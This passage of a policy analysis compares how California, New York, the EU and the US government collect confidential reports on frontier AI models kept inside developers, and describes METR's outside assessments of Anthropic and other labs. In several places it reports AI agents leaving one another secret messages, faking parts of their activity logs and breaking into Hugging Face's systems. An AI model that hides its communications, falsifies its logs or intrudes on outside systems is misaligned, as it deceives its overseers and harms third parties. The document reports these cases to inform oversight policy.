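On the default schedule, each large developer would have had to submit at least three summaries by the start of December 2026. Cal OES does not have to publish how many it received. Its annual reports, which begin in January 2027, must cover critical safety incidents but need not cover the summaries. The public can therefore tell that the channel is open but can learn little about what developers have submitted.

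The Hugging Face intrusion, which involved both a released and an unreleased OpenAI model, is the best evidence of how the law works. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the hack caused none of these.

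The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. METR found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That comes close to the definition, but the developer is the first to judge whether the risk was materially greater. The research group LawAI concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, and that a report would have needed only "the scantest of information". The reporting form must ask for the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

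The summaries might have covered what the incident rules missed. Under SB 53, however, outsiders cannot find out whether OpenAI told Cal OES earlier in the year that its agents might break out of a test environment. If it did, the office took no action that the public could see. If it did not, its summaries left out one of the year's most important internal risks.

OpenAI now wants stronger rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) called for recommendations on having independent organisations verify the risk assessments developers file, and on counting more losses of control as incidents. The recommendations followed on 18 November and, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026),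 include independent testing during training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and transparency about automated AI research. If legislators adopt these recommendations, they will bring back, in stronger form, the check they gave up in 2025.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's, including the confidential quarterly summaries. Kwon and Casper note that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. They add that the act has no whistleblower protections of its own and covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Large developers must also register with the Department of Financial Services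 before they develop or use a frontier model in New York, and renew every two years.

Illinois has passed a similar law. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that the Illinois law, unlike California's and New York's, requires a yearly independent audit.

The European Union asks for more detail, but usually later. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers can sign a Code of Practice to show how they comply. Signatories give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a safety framework that describes their procedures in general terms. They must also submit a model report that describes what the model can do and gives detailed test results, but only when they place the model on the market.

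European confidentiality rules are more specific than California's. Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, secure what they receive, and delete it when they no longer need it. The deletion requirement would have limited the damage in some of the American breaches.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
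| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| What it receives on models still inside the company | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments | General safety framework |
| Usual timing | Every three months | Every three months | Detailed model report due at market placement |
| How officials learn which developers are covered | No register | Register, renewed every two years | Notice that a model will pass a computing threshold |
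| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Depends on the harm |

A developer must submit the European notice within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. Officials may therefore know that a large model exists some time before they learn what it can do.

A regulator that received the European report, but on the American schedule, would be much better informed than any of these three. Its files would also be more attractive to thieves, so there would be a stronger case for setting deletion dates and for having the regulator read the report on the developer's premises.

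### Where the rules fail for models that stay inside

Kwon and Casper compared these laws in January 2026 and found that under all of them it is hard to tell when internal use begins. SB 53 and RAISE both require developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results. A model may also go from an experiment to everyday work without anyone deciding to deploy it. The quarterly summary covers internal use of any extent, but a developer that decides its use is not yet extensive can put off the review, and may then have no assessment to summarise.

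European law is unclear about whether it covers models used only inside the company that developed them. The AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the market, which seems to exclude internal models. But under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Under another provision, putting a system into service can include the developer's "own use". Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models in daily use are probably covered, because staff use them with tools and connections to other software.

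If that is right, there seems to be little reason for the model report to wait for public release, although Kwon and Casper assume elsewhere that it does. A developer that wants to report late will favour the narrower interpretation, and the Commission could settle the matter by publishing its own interpretation.

Changes to a model after its assessment are harder to deal with. Suppose a developer assesses its browser model in January. In February it trains the model further on the company's own code, lets it run programs and connects it to other models. Each change is small, but by March the model can do things that nobody tested in January. If the developer has not reassessed the model, its next summary can accurately repeat the old one and still omit these new capabilities.

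The European Code's wording handles this better. It requires an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example when the model gets access to new tools or uses more computing power per answer. But the developer judges whether its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined", and it can find each of ten changes immaterial even if their combined effect is material. Charnock and colleagues' proposal to report after every significant change has the same weakness unless the law defines "significant".

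Kwon and Casper describe, as one option, tying new assessments to specific events, such as a test result that shows a dangerous ability or the use of a model for a new kind of high-stakes work. For the browser model, the event might be its first working exploit against an up-to-date browser. An official could check afterwards whether that had happened, which is much easier than deciding whether a change was material. But a developer might train its model to avoid triggering an assessment, and the list of events would need frequent revision.

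Officials also have very little to check a developer's account against, because the summary may be their only source on an internal model. New York's register shows which developers to watch, but not which models they use or how capable those models are.

Sources disagree about how much officials can verify. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that SB 53 empowers government bodies to check what companies say about risk. Kwon and Casper find no mechanism for verifying a summary. The text of the law supports Kwon and Casper. Cal OES has no express power to demand the assessment behind a summary, question the staff who did it or test the model. The attorney general might obtain documents in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue. The Carnegie description fits the documents companies publish better than it fits the confidential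 summaries. In February 2026, for instance, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI believes it complied, and that the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The simplest fix is to let the regulator request the full assessment whenever a summary raises concerns. Kwon and Casper list several options without recommending any. A law could go further and require developers to submit the underlying test data. It could also scale fines to revenue, as the EU already does, or ban developers from releasing models until they have met their internal obligations. A ban would put pressure on a company that depends on selling models, but little on one that had decided to keep its best model for internal use.

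### How to tell whether a secret channel works

Outsiders cannot tell a well-run confidential channel from one that nobody reads, because neither produces any news. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could become an administrative formality if the office does not analyse and share them. The foundation also complains that developers must file even when nothing has changed. But a signed statement that nothing has changed takes little effort to write, and it is useful later if it turns out to be false.

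Without revealing what the summaries contain, the office could publish how many developers filed, how many were late and which schedules they chose. It could also publish how many people read the summaries and whether any of them have worked on frontier models. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined Cal OES, which is a small encouraging sign. The most useful figure would probably be how often the office asked developers follow-up questions. A year of short summaries and no questions would suggest that nobody was reading them carefully.

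Officials can also check some confidential summaries after a model's release, when the developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. They can compare this with what the developer told them while the model was still internal. If the public document describes a serious risk that the developer had known about for four months and left out of its confidential summary, confidential reporting has failed. The office could publish the number of releases it had checked and the number with such an omission, without naming a company. For models that are never released, officials can check the summaries against incidents and whistleblowers' reports instead. The Hugging Face intrusion is an obvious first case to check.

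An accurate summary can still be useless if nobody acts on it. Legislators should ask whether any summary has led a developer to change its precautions or officials to warn someone outside the company. Such warnings may require an amendment in California, where the law does not expressly let the office share the summaries. A state auditor or a few legislators meeting in private could also read a sample and report whether the summaries were specific enough to act on. The need-to-know rule might also have to change to give them access.

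The absence of known leaks is weak evidence of good security. It is more useful to ask when the office last authorized an attempt to break into its portal, and whether it fixed any flaws this exposed.

Cal OES could publish some of these facts without new legislation. Its first annual report must contain anonymised information about incidents, and SB 53 does not prevent the office from also reporting how many summaries it received and how often it asked for more information.

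## Reporting to the United States government or a clearinghouse

A state agency that learns of a dangerous capability can do little about it alone. Most American officials who understand cyberattacks and weapons work for the federal government, which can also warn banks, hospitals and software makers across the country. For about a year, until January 2025, the federal government required developers to report on models they were still training. Since then, federal reporting has been voluntary.

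### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden created the duty in Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Officials may not publish what a company submits in confidence under the act unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence. Under the Monsanto decision, a promise of secrecy with a stated exception like this is safer for the government than an unconditional one.

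The order covered companies that were training, or planned to train, a "dual-use foundation model". It provisionally set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, who held the weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to submit the results of safety tests, including whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, copy itself, or help someone make a biological weapon.

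The order's reporting requirements did not depend on release, so a developer whose internal model had found exploitable flaws in browsers would have had to report the test results even if it never meant to sell the model. But at first a developer had to report only the tests it had chosen to run, a weakness the order shared with California's law.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This ended the reporting duty before outsiders could judge whether the reports had been useful.

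In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues had already found four gaps while the order was in force. There were no robust tests for dangerous capabilities and no agreement on which capabilities were dangerous. People who found one had reasons not to tell the government. The order's reporting system limited the government's use of the information it received. No agency was clearly responsible for responding to some risks, such as models that deceive people or act on their own.

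Many of the experts interviewed complained, without prompting, that the definitions were too vague. Vague definitions can lead a company that fears punishment for silence to report everything, making the few important reports hard to find. They can also lead a company that doubts the law will protect its report to send nothing.

### The voluntary framework of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order required officials to design a framework within 60 days through which developers could voluntarily show their models to the government. It does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance approval for new models.

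The framework applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA consults other officials and uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models qualify. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens or automating AI research, but poor at hacking, would apparently not qualify. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports a somewhat different definition from people briefed on the finished framework: a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. They said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

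A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property during the review.

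The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) led the design of the framework. According to Axios, officials from several agencies carry out the reviews, and the government must keep the models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Employees would have limited access during the review, but it is unclear whose employees these are. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's staff. If that is right, the framework restricts internal deployment, which would be unusual. But the order's insider-risk rules concern the government's access, so the limit may apply only to officials.

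The Congressional Research Service raises two concerns similar to the developers' objections. Sensitive details about models would collect in federal systems, where attackers might look for them, and companies might face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data. The government can avoid much of the second problem because officials who can run a model can find out what it does without asking how the developer built it. If a legislature made the review compulsory, it could limit questions about how a model was built to cases where the tests leave a serious risk unexplained.

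### Whether it covers a model that is never released

The review period ends when the developer plans to share the model with partners, so it does not depend on a public launch and would cover a restricted release like that of Claude Mythos Preview. But if a developer intends to keep a model to itself, there is no planned release from which to count back 30 days. The developer could still volunteer the model, since the order lets it ask about anything "under development", but nothing in the framework would prompt it to.

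Officials have also encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible. This makes sense if the purpose is to learn what customers and attackers will soon have, because tests of an early version go out of date. Late testing is less useful for learning about internal deployment, because the company may have been using the model to write code for months before officials see it.

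Unlike the 2023 order, the 2026 order does not cover these months. The Congressional Research Service adds that the voluntary scheme will miss models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks.

The government can press a developer to cooperate. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing for the framework's text, describes in its *Complaint* (2026) a Commerce Department directive to Anthropic on 12 June. Within ninety minutes, Anthropic suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department used an export-control power it had never before used to control access to an AI model, and lifted the controls on 30 June. After that, a company with products on sale has good reason to volunteer, but the government can't put pressure on a developer by suspending sales of a model that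 has no customers.

Developers sometimes report anyway, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses their unreleased models found. These cases are evidence that developers will report some important findings voluntarily. Outsiders can't tell from them whether developers report all such findings, because they never hear about the ones a company keeps to itself.

### The rules the government will not publish

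On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that just because the framework was unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials briefed invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details.

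Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework and related records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and sued them on 1 September. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the thresholds. By mid-September the government had produced 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) thought they revealed very little. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government still declined to produce key documents.

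The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of what it is withholding:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, and internal deliberations |
| A May draft of an executive order on AI security, which discusses legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
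| 28 messages telling developers which partners may have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

The government will find it awkward to defend withholding the framework itself on national security grounds. That exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified, and in August a White House official described the framework as unclassified. The government can sometimes classify a document after someone has requested it, but a judge may ask what has changed since the official's statement.

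The government withholds the partners' names because they come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted. A customer list can be a trade secret. But the government decides whether to let one bank use a model months before its competitors, and keeping the list confidential also hides that decision from the public. The government could publish its criteria for choosing partners, and how many it has approved in each industry, without naming any customers.

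Outside the lawsuit, the White House has said little about why it wants secrecy, and it did not respond when Semafor asked. There are good reasons to hide the benchmark, since a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign state could learn which abilities worry the United States. These reasons do not apply to the procedure for submitting a model. The objections about trade secrets, theft and racing concern information about a developer's models, which a seven-page procedure need not contain.

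### Complaints from critics and smaller developers

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling". He objected to rules that are both secret and voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

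Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan objects to the choice of recipient. She has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of the most advanced models in a civilian framework, because she thinks people can see and question a civilian agency's work more easily than the security services' work.

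Smaller developers that officials have not briefed cannot tell whether their next model is covered or what they would have to hand over, and Semafor reports industry concern that they will stay out for this reason. Developers that publish their models' weights are spared a review because the framework leaves open models out, but they worry that customers may come to prefer closed models that they regard as government-approved. Nolan reports that some of these developers do not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

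The large developers, by contrast, helped to shape the rules: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. Keeping the rules secret may therefore give some companies an advantage over their rivals, whereas the usual competition objection is that disclosure would do so.

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models and the chance to publish tests like those it ran on Mythos and GPT-5.5.

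*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the administration's record of retaliating against AI companies among Protect Democracy's reasons for suing. Developers also have reason to worry about retaliation. A company that thinks officials may use a report against it in an unrelated dispute will report as little as it can. Published rules on what officials may do with a report would make candour less risky.

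### The end of public capability reports

The government has also reportedly stopped publishing its own findings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, used to publish some of its results. The administration told it to stop in June 2026, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes this as a pause while officials implement the new executive order.

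The pause has lasted longer than the drafting of the framework. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) added that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

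A report on an unreleased model could help a rival or a thief, so delaying publication may be reasonable. Secrecy is harder to justify once a model is on sale, because anyone can test it and rivals learn little from a government report that they could not find out themselves. Browser makers and hospitals lose the most when the centre stops publishing, because they cannot run such tests as well as it can.

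The halt also shows a weakness in confidential reporting to an agency that answers to the president. Officials could stop publishing what they learn, without any change in the law, while developers keep submitting models. Congress could prevent this by requiring the agency to publish a summary within a fixed time after each release and letting it withhold details only for stated reasons.

### What the Hugging Face incident left unreported

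On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, including an unreleased one. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers later traced the start of the incident to early May, though the company may not have noticed anything then.

No federal AI rule required OpenAI to tell anyone. The voluntary framework did not exist yet, and the order behind it provides for access to models before release, not for incident reports. The states' incident rules arguably did not apply either. The July disclosures and the 37-page technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August were largely the companies' own choice.

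*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, lists what outsiders still did not know in late July: how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, how soon it alerted Hugging Face, whether earlier incidents should have warned it, when it would start using the models again, and with what safeguards. Someone deciding whether to disconnect a system or warn other companies would need most of these answers within days.

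Arnold and Llerena would make the duty to report an event depend on how much officials and the public could learn from it. Developers might have to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures, even if nobody had been hurt. They would always have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control over one. They would report periodically on models inside the company, which would also remove the temptation to rush an assessment just before a launch.

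They would also let an agency decide by regulation what a report must contain, and investigate when a report isn't enough. In an emergency, the developer could send a short notice first and a full account after dealing with the problem. Risk assessments would have to meet a minimum standard. States could share reports on internal models with federal officials, sharing that some state laws restrict.

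Surprising behaviour is common in research, so a developer could reasonably object that such a broad trigger would produce a report every time a model did something odd. Arnold and Llerena would keep most reports short and let developers combine and anonymise some. An official could also narrow the trigger to surprises that affect systems outside the test, which would still cover the Hugging Face case.

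Compulsory reporting would be fairer to OpenAI too. Under the present rules, a company that describes its failure in detail attracts more scrutiny than one that says nothing.

### A coordinator between developers and defenders

O'Brien and colleagues designed their proposal around the people who have to respond to a capability. They borrowed from computer security, where a coordinator often passes a researcher's report of a flaw to the software's maker before the public hears of it. They would do the same for "dual-use" capabilities, such as helping non-experts make weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading human control. It would work like this:

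1. A finder obtains evidence of the capability. The finder may be the developer, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, a government office that Congress would choose. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.
3. The coordinator judges how serious and urgent the report is, using terms that developers and agencies have agreed in advance.
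4. It passes the important reports to defenders. These are mainly groups of agencies, each with a lead agency for one kind of risk, but they can include companies.
5. The defenders investigate and prepare before the capability becomes public knowledge.

Suppose the developer of the browser model sends the coordinator a report in March and plans to release the model in September. The coordinator asks CISA to lead. CISA checks the evidence, warns the browser makers in confidence, and arranges for them to run the model on their own code, perhaps on the developer's computers. The browser makers repair the flaws they find, fixing the most dangerous ones before the public hears about the capability. Hospitals and banks get ready to install the updates quickly.

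The United States already has part of this system. On 14 July 2026 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 called for. It collects reports of software flaws, checks them, ranks them by urgency and coordinates the repairs. It could take the list of flaws that the browser model found. But the order does not ask it to collect reports on what models can do, so it might never learn that a model can produce a new list every week, or that a competitor will have a similar model by summer. GOLD EAGLE also relies on legal protections for companies that share information, and Congress has been renewing those protections for short periods.

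An AI capability differs from a software flaw because it remains after defenders have repaired everything they can find, and other developers will reach it too. A software flaw usually has one maker, and the danger falls once users have installed the repair. Publishing a capability may therefore never become completely safe, and a coordinator could use that as a reason never to publish. The law should set a date by which the coordinator must either tell the public that the capability exists or explain to an independent reviewer why it has not done so.

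The coordinator can limit leaks by sending each defender only what it needs. A browser maker needs to know the kind of flaw and have a way to test for it, while an agency planning for hospitals may need only a date and a rough estimate of severity.

A coordinator also needs people who can tell whether a developer's evidence is sound. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute for this purpose. The institute later became the testing centre that has stopped publishing.

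### Reports on how AI builds AI

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy nonprofit in Washington, proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working on the government's relationship with developers.

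This would fill a gap in the federal framework. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking, so it could miss a model that is harmless in itself but doubles the speed of its developer's research. If internal models are speeding up research, officials who see only finished models will repeatedly have less time to prepare than they expected.

To comply with such a duty, a developer would have to record which steps of building a model it had handed to AI, such as writing training code, choosing experiments or checking results, and measure each step the same way in every report. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but is a poor measure of automation, since a company can automate most of its coding and still depend on people for ideas. The time from proposing an experiment to getting a result would be more informative, as would the share of changes that a human expert reviews. The recipient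 would compare successive reports and ask questions when a figure jumped.

Such reports are more sensitive than a statement that a capability exists, because they describe methods and a rival could use them to decide which parts of its own research to automate. They are also similar to the facts that Charnock and colleagues think are most likely to start a race. The case for confidential reporting is stronger here than for the browser model, where outsiders have repairs to make. The public could still learn whether AI is speeding up research across the industry if the recipient publishes the trend but not each company's figures.

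### What the government could offer in return

Stix and colleagues suggest that developers tell the government more about their internal models in exchange for help with security and energy. Developers need help defending against hostile states' hackers, and federal permits and land can be useful for supplying the large amounts of electricity their data centres need.

The trade would suit a developer that never releases its best model, because the government can offer it a benefit that doesn't depend on a product launch. This would also be the benefit that a legislature has to offer such a developer in return for its trade secrets.

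Energy is the more doubtful of the two incentives. A developer with more electricity can train larger models sooner, so offering it in exchange for transparency would speed up the race, and officials who had supplied the power might be reluctant to hear that a model was dangerous. Small developers would gain less from the trade because they have less use for a new power station. Help with security has fewer of these drawbacks, though the government would have to publish the terms so that every developer could see what it must report and what it would get.

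## Letting an outside assessor in and agreeing what it may publish

California's officials cannot demand the assessment behind a developer's summary, and federal officials test a model only if its developer volunteers it. An outside assessor can see more than either if the developer lets it in and the two agree on what it may publish. The nonprofit METR made two such agreements in 2026. Under the first, it studied four companies and wrote one report on the industry. Under the second, it spent eleven weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

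### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while it reasons). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR assessed companies rather than particular models, so it can repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a product launch.

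METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report, whereas under some earlier arrangements METR had to submit its evaluations for approval. METR sent them a draft one week before publication as notice, and made only minor changes in response, to correct errors or add information the companies offered.

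The companies therefore controlled which facts METR could publish, but not its conclusions. This division is sensible because a developer can own a secret fact but has no comparable claim over an outsider's opinion of its risks. It still gives the company some influence over how convincing the conclusions are, since readers have less reason to believe a harsh judgement if the company has withheld the evidence for it.

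Any company could also leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. That made it easier to join a process nobody had tried before. But readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. A company with bad results has the most reason to leave, so the reports that appear could make the industry look safer than it is.

A company that stayed could redact facts about itself or have METR report them without naming it. METR also tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. This makes it harder for rivals to learn who is ahead in the race, while the public still learns that a problem exists somewhere in the industry. But customers and officials don't learn which company has to fix it. The anonymity is also weak, because each participant knows its own answers and has only three others to guess from.

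The published report says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is more useful than a blacked-out passage, which leaves readers guessing whether the missing text would change those conclusions. But METR decided what counted as important, and it admits that this was subjective. The companies also removed some interesting supporting details that the report does not mention.

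### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The second exercise ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for analysing data.

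METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures for computing power and headcount, and Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. It also learned when each model became available to most employees, which let it place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests.

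Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's index of many benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

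METR then asked what had caused the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training compute and thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Research as a whole may speed up by less than that, because an engineer who sets up an experiment quickly may still have to wait for the training run.

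### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the redaction terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk but removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

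METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says that the descriptions in the table and elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the secret. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment or see the unredacted text, describes the largest gaps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also does so in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

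| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Is progress faster? | AECI scores, including those of unreleased models | A wide range of other evidence |
| How much of this is due to AI? | A guess of about 80% | METR's reasons for crediting AI |
| Could something stop it from accelerating further? | A conclusion that METR saw no such bottleneck | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

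Readers can see the scores, so they can argue with METR about whether progress is faster. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at public models could claim that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed. The scores of newer internal models make that claim hard to defend. Anthropic let METR publish those scores, which disclosed how capable its unreleased models were without disclosing how it had built them.

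Nobody outside the two organisations can check METR's guess about AI's share in the same way, but forecasters are already relying on it, so any error in it also affects their forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's two headline figures to conclude that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*. They all now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Before METR's report, the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

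Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but the unseen case could also be weaker than it seems, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remain significantly uncertain about it.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic also gave METR the private version of its August 2026 risk report to compare with the published one. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied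 a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

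Someone who read only the public version would have been right that AI was speeding up the research a good deal, but wrong about how sure Anthropic was that the speed-up was below 2, and probably about how close it was to 2. An official could reasonably have taken the sentence to mean there was still time to prepare for automated research, when Anthropic thought it might already have passed the figure in its policy.

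The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the doubt. Secrecy is a poor reason for that omission, because the private wording doesn't describe a training method or a weakness in a safeguard. A rival that had already read "not yet by a factor of 2" would have learned little from hearing that the true figure might be slightly higher. Anthropic also could have redacted the private wording from METR's work in November but did not. The wording may have been more sensitive in August, but if so, it stopped being sensitive within three months.

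In other respects the public version was very open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The public version described an internal model, "Model 2", which Anthropic did not plan to release. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Claude Mythos 5, the strongest of the company's earlier named models compared on AECI, an index of general ability, scored 50.3%. Model 2 led it by only 1.5 points on that index, so a reader who had seen only AECI scores would have missed most of Model 2's advantage in research.

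An assessor comparing a private report with its public version should therefore start with the sentences about the developer's own thresholds, where a company has the most reason to choose its words favourably. The assessor should also check that both versions express the same degree of confidence. The public got this comparison only on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the risk report covered. That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra reads METR's report as showing that the company had already met it.

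### How METR guards developers' secrets

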